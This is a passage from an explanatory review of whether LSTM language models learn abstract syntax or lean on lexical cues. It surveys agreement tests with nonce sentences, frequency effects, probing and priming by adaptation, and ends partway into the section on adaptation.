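# Whether LSTM language models encode abstract syntax or lexical cues, and how to tell

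## What the question means and which explanations compete

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words so far. In the late 2010s, many research models were long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), neural networks that process text one word at a time and carry a memory forward. An LSTM language model learns only by predicting the next word in plain text, without any instruction in grammar. Yet it often favours the grammatically correct word, even when misleading words come before it.

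There are two broad explanations for this success. The network may have learned abstract syntactic properties, which are features of sentence structure that stay the same when the words change. Or it may rely on lexical cues, which are information carried by particular words or the words that usually appear with them, and which the network can use without analyzing the sentence. In most ordinary sentences, both would lead to the same prediction, so the evidence has to come from sentences where the predictions differ.

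Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, reject some linguists' argument that a system trained on strings of words can only hold statistics about strings. People learn language from a stream of sound, and it does not follow that they can represent only patterns of sound. Their reply is right, but it shows only that such a system could learn more than string statistics. Experiments are needed to find out what a given network has learned. Futrell and Mahowald themselves cite recurrent networks that learned to turn statements into questions using a rule about word order, when the correct rule refers to structure.

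### How an LSTM reads a sentence

The network turns each incoming word into a vector, a list of numbers. It combines this vector with its hidden state, the vector it holds after the previous word, to compute a new hidden state. An output layer converts the new hidden state into one score for every word in the vocabulary, and the softmax function rescales these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The network cannot go back to its earlier hidden states, as Linzen and Baroni point out in *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* (2020), a review of this research. Its current vectors must therefore contain any information about the start of the sentence that it will need later.

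Older recurrent networks did this poorly. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *RNNs and LSTMs*, trace the trouble partly to a double duty: the hidden state had to serve the present prediction and also preserve material for later ones. The LSTM splits the work. Beside the hidden state it keeps a second vector, the memory cell, and three gates control what passes in and out. A gate is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, which the network computes afresh at each word. The forget gate multiplies the old contents of the cell, so that a value near 1 keeps an entry and a value near 0 wipes it. The input gate sets how much new material enters, and the output gate how much of the cell reaches the hidden state and so bears on the next prediction. In symbols, with ⊙ for multiplication entry by entry:

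cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ gₜ

hₜ = oₜ ⊙ tanh(cₜ)

Here c is the memory cell, h the hidden state, and f, i and o the forget, input and output gates. The vector g holds candidate values computed from the current word and the previous hidden state, and tanh maps each number into the range from −1 to 1.

Suppose one entry of the cell is 0.9 after a plural noun, and four more words come before the verb. With the input gate closed and the forget gate at 0.99, the entry is still about 0.86 when the verb is due. With the forget gate at 0.5, it falls to about 0.06, and the plural is nearly lost. The weights that compute the gates are learned in training, without a hand-written rule for remembering subjects. *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (2019) describes a trained network in which one unit drives the gates of two others in this way, as a "remember flag" for singular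 or plural.

The LSTM became the test case because its equations contain nothing about phrases or trees. Any such structure it learns comes from the text and its general-purpose architecture, though Linzen and Baroni stress that this architecture has biases of its own. LSTMs were also small enough to train many times, which matters because networks that differ only in their starting weights can end up handling grammar differently. Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) trained a network of 50 hidden units 20 times from different random starting weights in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, the first study of agreement in LSTMs. Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018) trained 68 LSTM variants for each of four languages in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*.

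Transformers, which use attention instead of recurrence to draw on all the earlier words, have replaced LSTMs in leading systems. The August 2026 draft of the standard textbook, Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), covers transformers in its core volume on large language models and leaves LSTMs to a later one. But researchers still study LSTMs. *Generalizations across filler-gap dependencies in neural language models* (2024) used Gulordava and colleagues' LSTM, which has two layers of 650 units, partly because its 90 million tokens of Wikipedia training text are open to inspection. The paper also cites evidence that LSTMs and transformers do about equally well on tests of syntactic generalisation when trained on equal amounts of text. This is a reason to keep taking LSTM results seriously, but it doesn't mean that a finding about a transformer also holds for an LSTM.

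### Surprisal

Most of the experiments measure a model's preferences by surprisal, the negative log probability that it gives to a word. *Neural Language Models as Psycholinguistic Subjects* (2019) writes it in terms of the hidden state just before the word:

S(wₜ) = −log₂ p(wₜ | hₜ₋₁)

Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is in base 2. For example, suppose a model gives "are" a probability of 1/8 and "is" a probability of 1/32 after "The keys to the cabinet" (invented figures). The surprisal is then 3 bits for "are" and 5 bits for "is". The 2-bit difference means that "are" is four times as probable as "is" under the model.

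The measure comes from psycholinguistics, where surprisal theory ties the effort of reading a word to how unexpected it is. *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026) describes surprisal in that theory as a bottleneck between sentence structure and reading effort, so any model that assigns probabilities to words can be used to calculate it. Even an n-gram model will do, although it only counts short word sequences and cannot represent sentence structure. This flexibility is convenient for a theory of reading, but it makes surprisal hard to interpret here, because a low value shows that the network gave a word high probability without showing why.

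### Agreement, relative clauses and gaps

In English, a present-tense verb agrees with its subject, as in "the key is" and "the keys are". Linzen and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with "The keys to the cabinet are on the table". The verb is plural because it agrees with "keys", the head of the subject phrase, even though the nearest noun is the singular "cabinet", which is part of a modifier. A noun that comes between the subject and the verb and differs from the subject in number is called an attractor. Modifiers can be added without limit, so a sentence can contain several attractors. In an example from Lappin (2026), *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, three singular nouns separate the subject "students" from the verb "submit": a program, a department and a colleague who teaches there. None of them affects the verb's form.

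A rule of agreeing with the nearest noun is sometimes wrong, but not often. Most subjects stand close to their verbs with no other noun in between, and a network that Linzen and colleagues gave only the nouns of each sentence, in order, still predicted the verb's number correctly about 95 per cent of the time. High accuracy on ordinary text is thus weaker evidence of syntax than high accuracy on sentences with attractors, which are nouns between the subject and verb that differ from the subject in number.

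A relative clause is a clause that modifies a noun. In "The book that my cousin liked", an example from *Using Priming to Uncover the Organization of Syntactic Representations* (2019), the words "that my cousin liked" specify which book. The writer can omit "that", so "The book my cousin liked" also contains a relative clause, though no word marks it.

The verb "liked" needs an object, but none follows it in either version. Readers understand "the book" in the empty position. Linguists call this position a gap and the displaced phrase that belongs there a filler. *What do RNN Language Models Learn about Filler-Gap Dependencies?* (2018) examined gaps in questions, such as "I know who you insulted yesterday", where "who" is the filler and the gap follows "insulted". The sentence becomes ungrammatical if "your aunt" is put into the gap, or if the gap stays and "that" replaces "who". Gaps make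 an interesting test because they contain no word for a network to memorise, so it can detect them only from the surrounding words.

### Five explanations for one prediction

An LSTM that has read "The dogs that the neighbour feeds" should give "bark" a higher probability than "barks". If it does, there are at least five possible explanations.

The least abstract explanation is memory for particular words. "Bark" may be more common in the training text than "barks", or this exact string of words may have appeared there. If frequency is the reason, the network will also give "bark" the higher probability after a singular subject.

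A network could also get agreement right without any notion of a subject, by learning which words tend to occur together. Gulordava and colleagues give the example "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark", where a network can choose the right verb form because dogs are the sort of thing that barks and neighbourhoods are not.

Function words, the grammatical words such as "that", "by" and "the", are the next kind of lexical cue. "That" after a noun strongly suggests that another noun and its verb will follow, and that the verb after those will belong to the earlier noun. Linzen and colleagues built pairs such as "The toys of the boy" and "The toys that the boy", in which the choice between "of" and "that" determines whether the next verb should agree with "toys" or with "boy". A network could learn a special response to "that" and look as if it had learned relative clauses. The response would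 fail on "The dogs the neighbour feeds bark", which has the same structure without "that".

This is not necessarily cheating, because languages partly encode syntactic structure through word order, function words and inflections. *Schrödinger's Tree* (2021) calls these "coding properties" and distinguishes them from the structure itself. For example, English expresses "from the room" with a separate word for "from", while Finnish uses an ending in the single word "huoneesta". Human readers rely on such signals too. The question is whether the network responds only to a particular signal or forms a representation that other signals would also evoke. This is hard to establish. *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning* (2026) acknowledges that even a broad set of grammatical tests on sentences absent from the training data cannot fully rule out surface cues.

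A network might instead have learned an order of word classes. In the example, it could link the sequence plural noun, "that", singular noun, singular verb to a plural verb, whatever the words are. Cruder rules of this kind include agreeing with the nearest noun, which gives "barks" here, and agreeing with the first noun, which gives "bark". LSTMs may use something like the first-noun rule, since Linzen and Baroni report evidence that they give undue weight to the first noun of a sentence. Both this rule and real syntax predict "bark" in the example, but they make different predictions for "In the garden the dogs bark", where the first noun is singular and the subject is plural.

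The most abstract explanation is that the network has something equivalent to hierarchical structure. It treats "the dogs that the neighbour feeds" as one unit with "dogs" as its head, and makes the verb agree with the head. The other words in the unit don't affect agreement, so the verb is still "bark" after "the dogs that the neighbour with a red car and a sister in Leeds feeds".

### Taking the cues away

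Each explanation points to a manipulation that would remove what it relies on.

| Explanation | What would favour "bark" | Manipulation that removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Memory for particular words | A frequent word form or a familiar string | New content words, with singular and plural versions in equal number |
| Typical word partners | Dogs bark, neighbours do not | New content words drawn at random, so that noun and verb are not usual companions |
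| Function words | "That" announces a clause with its own verb | Matched function words: "that" in both of the sentences under comparison, or in neither |
| Order of word classes | A learned template or a rule about noun positions | Equal word-class order with different structure |
| Hierarchical structure | "Dogs" is the head of the subject | Scrambled order, which keeps the words and destroys the structure |

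In the first four rows, a network that still succeeds after the manipulation did not depend on that cue alone. With scrambling, by contrast, an effect that survives must come from the words themselves. But scrambling destroys both the order of word classes and the hierarchy, so if an effect disappears, we can't tell which of the two it depended on.

Matching the order of word classes is the hardest control to arrange. Compare "the rumour that the boys started" with "the rumour that the boys lied". The word classes and the function words match, but "started" is missing its object, which leaves a gap, while "lied" needs no object. Only the verb distinguishes the two structures, so an experimenter would need many different verbs to rule out memory for a few of them. *Using Priming to Uncover the Organization of Syntactic Representations* briefly trains a finished model on one structure and measures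 the effect on others. For its comparison, it instead uses sentences with coordinated verbs that nearly match its relative clauses in words and order. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) keeps the structure and changes the sequence. It adds adjectives inside noun phrases, which should make no difference to a model that treats each noun phrase as a unit.

A network's failure on a manipulated sentence is harder to interpret than its success. Randomly replacing words can produce strings like "It stays the shuttle", an example from Gulordava and colleagues, in which "stays" has an object it does not normally take. A network that fails on such a sentence may have been relying on which words usually occur together, or the sentence may just be too unlike its training text.

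The five explanations are compatible. A network can store the subject's number using syntactic structure and also raise the probability of "bark" because dogs were mentioned earlier. These two influences add together, and either can be weak or strong. Lappin notes that the accuracy of LSTMs on agreement falls as more distracting nouns (attractors) intervene, as does human accuracy, so errors with attractors don't prove that structure is absent. A sensible experiment measures how much of an effect remains once a cue is removed.

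### Behaving, encoding and using

The claim that a network "has" syntax can also mean three different things. It can mean that the network behaves as if it had the structure, assigning higher probability to the correct verb form across suitably controlled sentences. It can mean that the hidden state encodes the structure, so that a probe (a small classifier trained on hidden states) can recover from the state after "feeds" that the subject was plural or that a relative clause has just ended. Or it can mean that the network uses what it encodes, in which case changing that part of the hidden state should change the choice between "bark" and "barks".

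A network may encode information without using it. Linzen and Baroni describe networks that learned to turn statements into questions, which requires moving the main clause's auxiliary to the front. Probes could recover that auxiliary from the networks' internal vectors, but they could recover the first auxiliary in the sentence equally well, even though it is irrelevant to the correct rule. This was true whichever auxiliary the network's behaviour depended on. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes in its survey of probing that the information a probe recovers may be left over from earlier processing.

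What a model encodes can also fail to predict how it behaves. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested whether the accuracy with which probes recovered sentence structure from 32 transformers predicted how often each model preferred a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical twin. They found no significant relation over the full test set. On individual sentences, the probe's success in finding the crucial link, such as the one between subject and verb, agreed with the model's success only 40 to 60 per cent of the time. The models may still hold structure in a form that these probes miss, but a probe score cannot replace a test of behaviour, at least in transformers.

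Philosophers have asked how much of this the word "representation" should require. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, sets three conditions: the activations carry information about the property, the system uses that information for its task, and the activations can misrepresent the property, which would explain the system's mistakes. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the third condition and objects that tying representation to a particular task makes the notion less general. For LSTMs and syntax, the second condition is the hardest to meet. Even so, a network can meet it without encoding abstract syntax, because it may find the subject by a crude rule, such as taking the first noun, and then store and use that noun's number.

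## Agreement tests with the content words replaced

Linzen and colleagues trained most of their networks directly on agreement. They took about 1.35 million Wikipedia sentences with a present-tense verb, cut each one off just before the verb, and trained an LSTM to predict whether the verb would be singular or plural. They used 9 per cent of the sentences for training and 90 per cent for testing, so that the test would include enough examples of even uncommon sentence types.

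This supervised LSTM was wrong in 0.83 per cent of the test sentences. Its error rate was 4.1 per cent with exactly one attractor and 17.6 per cent with four. A network that received only the nouns was wrong in up to 84 per cent of the sentences with four attractors, so the supervised LSTM must have used the other words to find the subject.

Linzen and colleagues trained another LSTM only to predict the next word, then compared the probabilities it gave to the two forms of the verb. It made errors in 6.78 per cent of all sentences, eight times as many as the supervised network, and did worse than chance on the hardest ones. Because a small network might lack the capacity to learn agreement, they also tested a language model from Google, an LSTM with more than 300 times as many units. With a single attractor, its error rate rose to 28.5 per cent, against 32.6 per cent for the small model on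 the same sentences. They concluded that next-word prediction is not enough to teach a network agreement.

Even the good supervised results may rest partly on lexical cues. In sentences with one attractor, the supervised network's error rate was 3.2 per cent without a relative clause, 9.9 per cent with a relative clause that began with a word such as "that", and 25 per cent with a relative clause that omitted this word. The network therefore depended heavily on function words.

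Knowing which words tend to go together could also help a model choose the verb's number. In "People from the capital often eat pizza", an example from Linzen and colleagues, people are more likely than the capital to be the ones eating. The researchers trained one supervised network with the verb itself as an extra input, and its error rate was 0.80 per cent instead of 0.83. But most sentences in the test are easy, so this small average gain doesn't show how much the verb's meaning helps when there are attractors.

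### How to build a nonce sentence

Gulordava and colleagues removed these lexical cues by testing agreement in nonce sentences, which are grammatical but meaningless. They started with English, Italian, Hebrew and Russian treebanks, which are collections of sentences annotated with word classes and grammatical links.

A program collected pairs of linked words, such as a noun and its verb, together with the word classes of the phrases between them. It kept a pattern only if the two words agreed in number in every instance, with at least ten singular and ten plural examples. English subject-verb pairs pass this filter, but verb-object pairs fail because any form of a verb can take a singular or plural object. At least three words also had to separate the pair. Italian yielded eight patterns and 119 test sentences. English, which marks agreement on few words, yielded two patterns and 41 sentences.

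In the first English pattern, a clause separates a noun from its verb, as in "the girl the boys like is". The second has two conjoined verbs with the first verb's object between them, as in "It presents the case for marriage equality and states", where "states" must match "presents".

The program then made nine nonce variants of each sentence by replacing every content word with a random word from the treebank that had the same word class and inflection. It kept the function words and punctuation. The last example became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". The program replaced singular nouns only with other singular nouns, so attractors remained attractors. It also avoided words that often belong to a second word class, because many English forms can be either a plural noun or a singular verb.

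In the test, the LSTM reads the sentence up to "and". It passes if it then gives "finds" a higher probability than "find". It doesn't matter if both words are extremely unlikely in such a sentence, because the test only compares them with each other.

The replacements had to be real words because this LSTM had a vocabulary of 50,000 whole words and no access to spelling. It would have processed every pseudoword (an invented string, like those used in later tests of probes) as the same "unknown" symbol.

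### What the baselines and the Italian speakers add

The table gives the percentage of correct choices. The figures for the two kinds of LSTM are averages over the five networks that best predicted ordinary text.

| | English, original | English, nonce | Italian, original | Italian, nonce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the more frequent form | 65.9 | 42.5 | 54.6 | 54.1 |
| 5-gram count model | 63.4 | 43.4 | 63.9 | 52.8 |
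| LSTM limited to five words | 70.2 | 58.2 | 81.8 | 78.0 |
| LSTM | 81.0 | 74.1 | 92.1 | 85.5 |
| Italian speakers | | | 94.5 | 88.4 |

The first row shows that replacing the words also removed a frequency cue. The correct verb form was usually the more common of the two in the training text for the original English sentences, but usually not for the nonce sentences. The score in that row fell by 23 points on the nonce sentences, while the full LSTM's score fell by 7 points without the same cue.

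The next two rows help to separate the ability to generalize to new word combinations from the ability to carry number over a longer distance. A count model has little information about an unfamiliar string of words, whereas an LSTM can process a new combination like similar ones in its training data. On English nonce sentences, the LSTM limited to five words scored 15 points higher than the count model, and the full LSTM, which can use the whole sentence, scored 16 points higher still. A five-word window only just covers the shortest test items, which have three words between the linked pair, so those last 16 points come largely from carrying number over a longer distance.

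Gulordava and colleagues showed the same Italian sentence beginnings to native speakers online and asked them to choose between the singular and plural forms. The speakers' accuracy was 6.1 points lower on nonce sentences than on the originals, and the LSTM's was 6.6 points lower. Some of the LSTM's drop may therefore come from the difficulty of reading nonsense, which affects people too. The speakers were also more likely to choose correctly on sentences where the LSTM strongly favoured the correct form.

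These LSTMs were not trained specifically on agreement, so the results challenge the earlier conclusion that models cannot learn agreement from next-word prediction. Gulordava and colleagues also tested their English LSTM on Linzen and colleagues' sentences, where it greatly outperformed the Google model and came close to the supervised network. They attribute the improvement to careful tuning. Those sentences kept their original words, so only the nonce results are evidence against the explanation that the LSTMs rely on which words often occur together.

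### How much the 41 English sentences can show

The English gap between 81.0 and 74.1 looks reassuringly small, but it rests on few sentences. Each original sentence is worth 2.4 percentage points, so the whole gap amounts to about three sentences. The usual formula for the standard error of a proportion gives

√(0.81 × 0.19 / 41) ≈ 0.061

or about 6 points. Accuracy on a much larger sample of similar sentences could plausibly lie anywhere between 69 and 93 per cent.

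Accuracy on the 369 nonce sentences has a standard error of about 2.3 points if each sentence counts as independent. But nine variants share each frame, so the true figure is higher, up to 6.8 points if a network always gets all nine right or all nine wrong. Even using 2.3 points, the standard error of the gap is about 6.5 points when the two sets are treated as separate samples. The gap is about one standard error, so the real effect of replacing the words could be anything from a slight gain to a loss of nearly 20 points. The standard deviations that Gulordava and colleagues report, 2.0 and 1.6 points, are smaller because they measure how much the five networks differ on the same sentences, not how much the result would change with other sentences.

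The nonce score itself is more reliable. It is more than three standard errors above the 50 per cent expected from guessing, even with the larger estimate of the error. The LSTM can therefore track number in English without relying on which words usually occur together, but the average shows only roughly how much those cues normally help.

The average also combines two opposite changes. Accuracy fell from 89.6 to 68.7 per cent for agreement across an embedded clause, but rose from 67.5 to 82.5 per cent for conjoined verbs. The overall averages imply about 25 sentences of the first kind and 16 of the second.

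Gulordava and colleagues attribute the low original score for conjoined verbs to sentences such as "if you have any questions or need", where the noun "needs" would also be acceptable. The replacement procedure removes many of these ambiguities because it favours words with a single word class. The 15-point rise is also little more than one standard error, since there are only 16 original sentences.

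The fall for embedded clauses is harder to dismiss because it is two to three times its standard error, depending on how independent the nine variants are. Replacing the original words cut the LSTM's advantage over guessing by more than half, from about 40 points to 19. Separating the subject from other nouns matters most in this pattern, and the result suggests that the English LSTM owed a good part of its success there to words that often occur together.

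Accuracy on the same pattern fell from 86.7% to 65.7% in Hebrew. In Italian it fell only from 93.3% to 92.5%, while Italian speakers' accuracy fell from 97.0% to 92.3%. Italian therefore provides the best evidence that LSTMs can handle agreement across a clause without familiar words. Gulordava and colleagues suggest that Italian's richer inflection and clearer word classes make a network more likely to track syntax.

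### Cues that survive the replacement

Richer inflection can also make the test easier. In the Italian phrase "un film inutile ma almeno festivo e giovanile" (a useless but at least festive and youthful film), the last adjective has to agree in number with the first. But "festivo", between them, is also singular, so the network can copy the number from a nearby word. On nonce sentences of this type, both the LSTM and the Italian speakers scored 98 per cent. Italian participles also agree with their nouns, and some of the phrases between subject and verb contain a participle, which may partly explain the high Italian score for that pattern.

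All nine variants keep the original function words, so a network that relies on the word "that" could still do so in each of them. The supervised network's errors in sentences without "that" show that such reliance is a real possibility.

The order of word classes also stays the same. Gulordava and colleagues argue that the networks cannot have memorised these orders, because the patterns are rare and the material inside them varies. Even in Hebrew, where the patterns are most common, each occurs in only about 0.8 per cent of sentences on average. This is a good argument against a stored template for the whole sequence, but a weaker one against a crude rule such as agreeing with the first noun, which needs no template and gives the right answer whenever the subject comes first.

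Replacing words can also break a verb's usual requirements, as in "It stays the shuttle", or give the sentence a second reading. One Italian nonce phrase means "truly pedestrian orchard of rules", with "pedestrian" intended to describe the orchard. The LSTM and the human participants both preferred the plural form of the adjective, which describes the rules instead. The test counts this as an error, although it is a reasonable reading.

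### Sensible sentences with interchangeable words

Another way to limit cues from words that often occur together is to use sentences in which every noun suits the verb equally well. Marvin and Linzen (2018), in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, used templates to generate about 350,000 pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one ungrammatical. In the grammatical sentence "The farmer near the parents smiles", either noun could plausibly smile, so the verb's meaning doesn't show which one is its subject. Marvin and Linzen trained an LSTM of the same size as Gulordava and colleagues' on the same Wikipedia text, and counted it correct when it gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

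| Position of the verb | Example | LSTM | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next to its subject | The author laughs | 94 | 96 |
| In a second clause | The bankers knew the officer smiles | 99 | 93 |
| After "and" | The senator smiles and laughs | 90 | 94 |
| After a prepositional phrase | The farmer near the parents smiles | 57 | 85 |
| After a subject relative clause | The officers that love the skater smile | 56 | 88 |
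| After an object relative clause | The farmer that the parents love swims | 50 | 85 |

The LSTM did well when the subject was close to the verb and hardly better than chance when a modifier came between them. The high score in the second row shows that it didn't just agree with the first noun, which would often give the wrong answer there. But agreeing with the nearest noun would succeed on that row and fail on many sentences in the last three.

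The 50 per cent in the last row combines very different results, so it doesn't mean that the network was guessing. The network was right 83 per cent of the time when both nouns were singular, but only 18 per cent of the time when the subject was plural and the noun inside the clause was singular. It often matched the verb to the nearer noun, and it also leaned towards singular verbs.

These scores are far below the 74 per cent that Gulordava and colleagues found on nonsense sentences in English. Marvin and Linzen think their own sentences are syntactically harder. Their results also call for caution because they come from a single LSTM trained on plain text. *Scalable Syntax-Aware Language Models Using Knowledge Distillation (2019)* reports results for ten LSTMs on the same test. On sentences with words such as "ever", which normally require an earlier negative like "no", the ten averaged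 86 per cent, whereas the original LSTM scored about 41.

Accuracy also depended on the verb, even in the simplest sentences, where the verb came right after its subject. The LSTM was correct every time for "is" and "are" but only 60 per cent of the time for "swims". Marvin and Linzen argue that a fully abstract representation of syntax would not produce this difference, because the structure is the same in both cases. They suggest that the network may not have learned the number of uncommon verbs well, or that its probabilities for uncommon words may be less reliable. In the second case, the network could have identified the subject correctly and still given the wrong verb form a higher probability.

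### What frequent verbs repair

One way to test the difference between "is" and "swims" is to use only common verbs. In *Quantity doesn't buy quality syntax with neural language models*, van Schijndel, Mueller and Linzen (2019) replaced the verbs in the templates with "is/are", "was/were" and "has/have". These verbs go with almost any subject, so word associations also give the model little help. They trained 125 LSTMs, one for each combination of five network sizes, five amounts of text from 2 million to 80 million words, and five samples of text per amount.

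When the verb was next to its subject, every network trained on at least 10 million words was nearly perfect, and even those trained on 2 million averaged 95.6 per cent. The poor result for "swims" is therefore better evidence about that verb than about the LSTM's ability to match a verb with an adjacent subject.

The models also made errors in sentences with an object relative clause. Accuracy reached about 80 per cent at best when "that" was present, and levelled off at around 70 per cent without it, as in "the movies the security guard has are good". The dependence on function words that Linzen and colleagues had found in a supervised network therefore also occurs in language models, even with very common verbs.

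The networks also did poorly on "the authors laugh and have books", where no other noun comes between the subject and the second verb. They did better on the longer "the authors know many different languages and have books". Increasing the training text from 10 million to 80 million words improved performance on the longer type but did not change it on the shorter one. A general rule for conjoined verbs would cover both, so the networks seem to have learned something tied to the length or content of the phrase. Van Schijndel and colleagues estimated that an LSTM would need more than 10 billion words of training text to match people on the constructions where it still did poorly.

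The choice of verb also complicates a recent comparison between transformers and human readers. *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing* (von der Malsburg and Padó, 2026) tested eleven transformers on sentences such as "The slogan on the posters were designed". People read the incorrect "were" faster after "posters" than after "poster", and the plural noun lowered the transformers' surprisal at "were" by about 2.4 bits. With object relative clauses, as in "The marines who the officer want to promote", results differed between models, and none reproduced the full human pattern.

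The sentences of the first kind all used "was" or "were", while those with relative clauses used ordinary verbs such as "want", which were much harder for the models to predict. Von der Malsburg and Padó doubt this explanation because it implies that larger models should have matched people better, and they didn't. Another possibility is that the models have no single agreement rule. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics (2025)* suggests that errors with attractors may come from a collection of narrower patterns. Neither work answers the question for LSTMs, which von der Malsburg and Padó left out.

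### Nouns that a network has rarely seen

If an LSTM stored agreement separately for each noun, it would need many examples of a noun before it could choose the right verb. Wilcox, Qian and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Structural Supervision Improves Few-Shot Learning and Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models*, using an LSTM trained on about a million words of newspaper text. They grouped nouns by frequency in the training text, from two to 100 occurrences, and used equal numbers of singular and plural nouns.

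The LSTM learned a noun's number quickly. When the verb came right after the noun, it was above chance in all eight groups, including nouns it had seen only twice. Among nouns it had seen only a few times, it did much better on singular ones than on plural ones, as if singular were its default. With a prepositional phrase between the noun and the verb, it was above chance in only one of the eight groups, and with an object relative clause, in two. The groups included nouns that had occurred 50 to 100 times, so unfamiliarity was not the main reason it often failed when a modifier came before the verb.

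That study also tested whether number carries over to a new construction. In questions such as "Is the president...?", unlike in statements, the verb comes before the noun, so the network has to predict a noun that matches the verb. Wilcox and colleagues used only nouns that had never appeared in such a question during training. The LSTM was above chance in all eight groups, while a 5-gram count model was above chance in none. The effect is modest, since no network reached 70 per cent, but memory for word sequences cannot explain it. The LSTM must have stored number as a property of the noun that it could use in more than one position.

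Research on transformers has produced conflicting results about frequency. Yu, Sie and colleagues (2020), in *Word Frequency Does Not Predict Grammatical Knowledge in Language Models*, measured how strongly three transformers preferred grammatical sentences for each of several hundred nouns. Frequency explained at most 0.1 per cent of the variation, even though some nouns were about 10,000 times as common as others. The models still did better on some nouns than on others, and they tended to do well on the same ones. They could also learn the grammatical number of an invented noun from five example sentences, which makes the lasting differences between real nouns even harder to explain.

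This doesn't necessarily conflict with the LSTM's trouble with "swims". Yu and colleagues varied the noun, which the model only has to read. Low frequency may hurt performance more when the model has to predict the word, as it does with the verb.

*FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) rebuilt BLiMP, a standard set of 67 kinds of English sentence pairs, with content words from three frequency ranges. Words in the rarest range occur roughly once per 6 million to 60 million words of text. Overall, seven transformers lost only 0.6 to 2.6 points of accuracy when rare words replaced common ones. On one kind of agreement, with a distracting noun inside a relative clause, accuracy rose by an average of 9 points across six of the models. White and Arase suggest that rare words remove misleading associations, so the models rely on inflection instead.

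The losses were mostly in sentences that require knowledge of a particular word. To reject "Splicers weren't flounced", a model has to know that "flounce" doesn't normally take an object. Accuracy on one type of passive sentence fell by 14 points. People also found some of the sentences with rare words difficult, and their accuracy fell from 97.7 to 87.7 per cent on the types where the models did worse.

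The rebuilt sentences also test how much models need familiar word combinations. White and Arase looked up pairs of linked content words, such as a verb and its object, in a large collection of American English. They found that 18 per cent of the pairs in the sentences with common words never occurred there, compared with 86 per cent in the sentences with the rarest words, yet average accuracy fell by only 1.5 points. These transformers needed familiar combinations much less than the English LSTM apparently did for agreement across a clause.

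Liu and Kim (2026), in *Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap*, found a much larger effect of frequency. A GPT-2 transformer trained on web text got 96 per cent of agreement pairs right when the words were common and 71 per cent when they were rare. A smaller one trained on 50 million words of child-directed language got 91 and 60 per cent. When the models could look up similar passages from a store of training text, accuracy on rare words rose to 83 per cent for the larger model and 76 per cent for the smaller. Passages with a matching sentence structure helped most.

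Liu and Kim sorted existing sentences by the average frequency of their content words, so their common-word and rare-word groups may also differ in structure or difficulty. White and Arase filled the same templates with words from each frequency range, which makes frequency a more likely cause of any difference they found. But they estimated frequency from outside sources, and a word that is rare in general may have been common in a particular model's training text. *LongTail-Swap (2025)* avoids that problem by grouping test words by how often they occurred in the training text.

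### Word partners as a way to learn the rule

The tests so far treat word co-occurrence as an alternative to syntax, but it could also help a network learn syntax. In *Collocational bootstrapping*, Hobbs and McCoy (2026) trained small transformers on artificial sentences such as "the singer by the dancer sings". All the nouns in a training sentence had the same number, so agreeing with the subject and agreeing with the nearest noun always gave the same verb form. The only clue to which noun determined the verb's form was that some subjects were more common than others with a given verb.

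Hobbs and McCoy controlled the strength of this hint with a number α, making the probability of a verb's r-th most common subject proportional to 1/r^α. When α is 0, every permitted subject is equally likely and the hint disappears. When α is very high, each verb nearly always has the same subject, so the network can memorise the pairs. Hobbs and McCoy then tested the networks on sentences in which the nouns differed in number, including noun-verb combinations that had never occurred in training.

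The networks learned to agree with the subject most reliably when α was about 1.4, which makes a verb's second most common subject about 38 per cent as frequent as its most common one. They succeeded even with the new combinations, so they had learned more than a list of pairs. When α was much lower or higher, they did not learn the rule reliably. Replacing the content words at test time can therefore show that a network no longer needs word partners, but the network may still have needed them to learn agreement.

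## Priming by adaptation and what it found for relative clauses

An agreement test measures only the form of one verb, so it can't show whether a network treats "the conspiracy that the employee welcomed" and "the conspiracy welcomed by the employee" as two versions of one construction. To study such questions, researchers borrowed priming, a method psychologists use on people.

English speakers can describe the same event as "The boy threw the ball to the dog" or "The boy threw the dog the ball". They are more likely to produce the version with "to", and they read it faster, after reading "The lawyer sent the letter to the client" than after reading "The lawyer sent the client the letter". Psychologists call this effect syntactic priming, the earlier sentence the prime, and the later one the target. Prasad and Linzen (2024), in *SPAWNing Structural Priming Predictions from a Cognitively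 Motivated Parser*, explain that if one prime primes a target more strongly than another does, researchers usually infer that people represent the target more similarly to the stronger prime. Priming can persist across ten unrelated sentences and build up over repeated primes, which suggests that it is partly a form of learning in which each sentence slightly adjusts what a reader expects next.

### One weight update per sentence

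Van Schijndel and Linzen (2018), in *A Neural Model of Adaptation in Reading*, gave an LSTM a comparable way to learn while it reads. After each sentence, their procedure computes the loss L, which is the network's average surprisal over the words, and changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it:

θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L

Here θ stands for the weights, ∇L is the gradient of the loss, and the learning rate η sets the size of the step. The network then predicts the next sentence with the new weights. Adaptation updates the weights only once per sentence, whereas ordinary training applies the same update rule over many passes through the text and gradually lowers the learning rate.

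Van Schijndel and Linzen used Gulordava and colleagues' LSTM. On ten narratives, adaptation lowered its perplexity from 141 to 87. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the average surprisal in bits, so average surprisal fell by about 0.7 bits per word. The adapted surprisals also matched the reading times of 181 people better than the original surprisals did. But a network could achieve both improvements just by giving higher probability to words that a story has already used, so they ran two tests of syntax.

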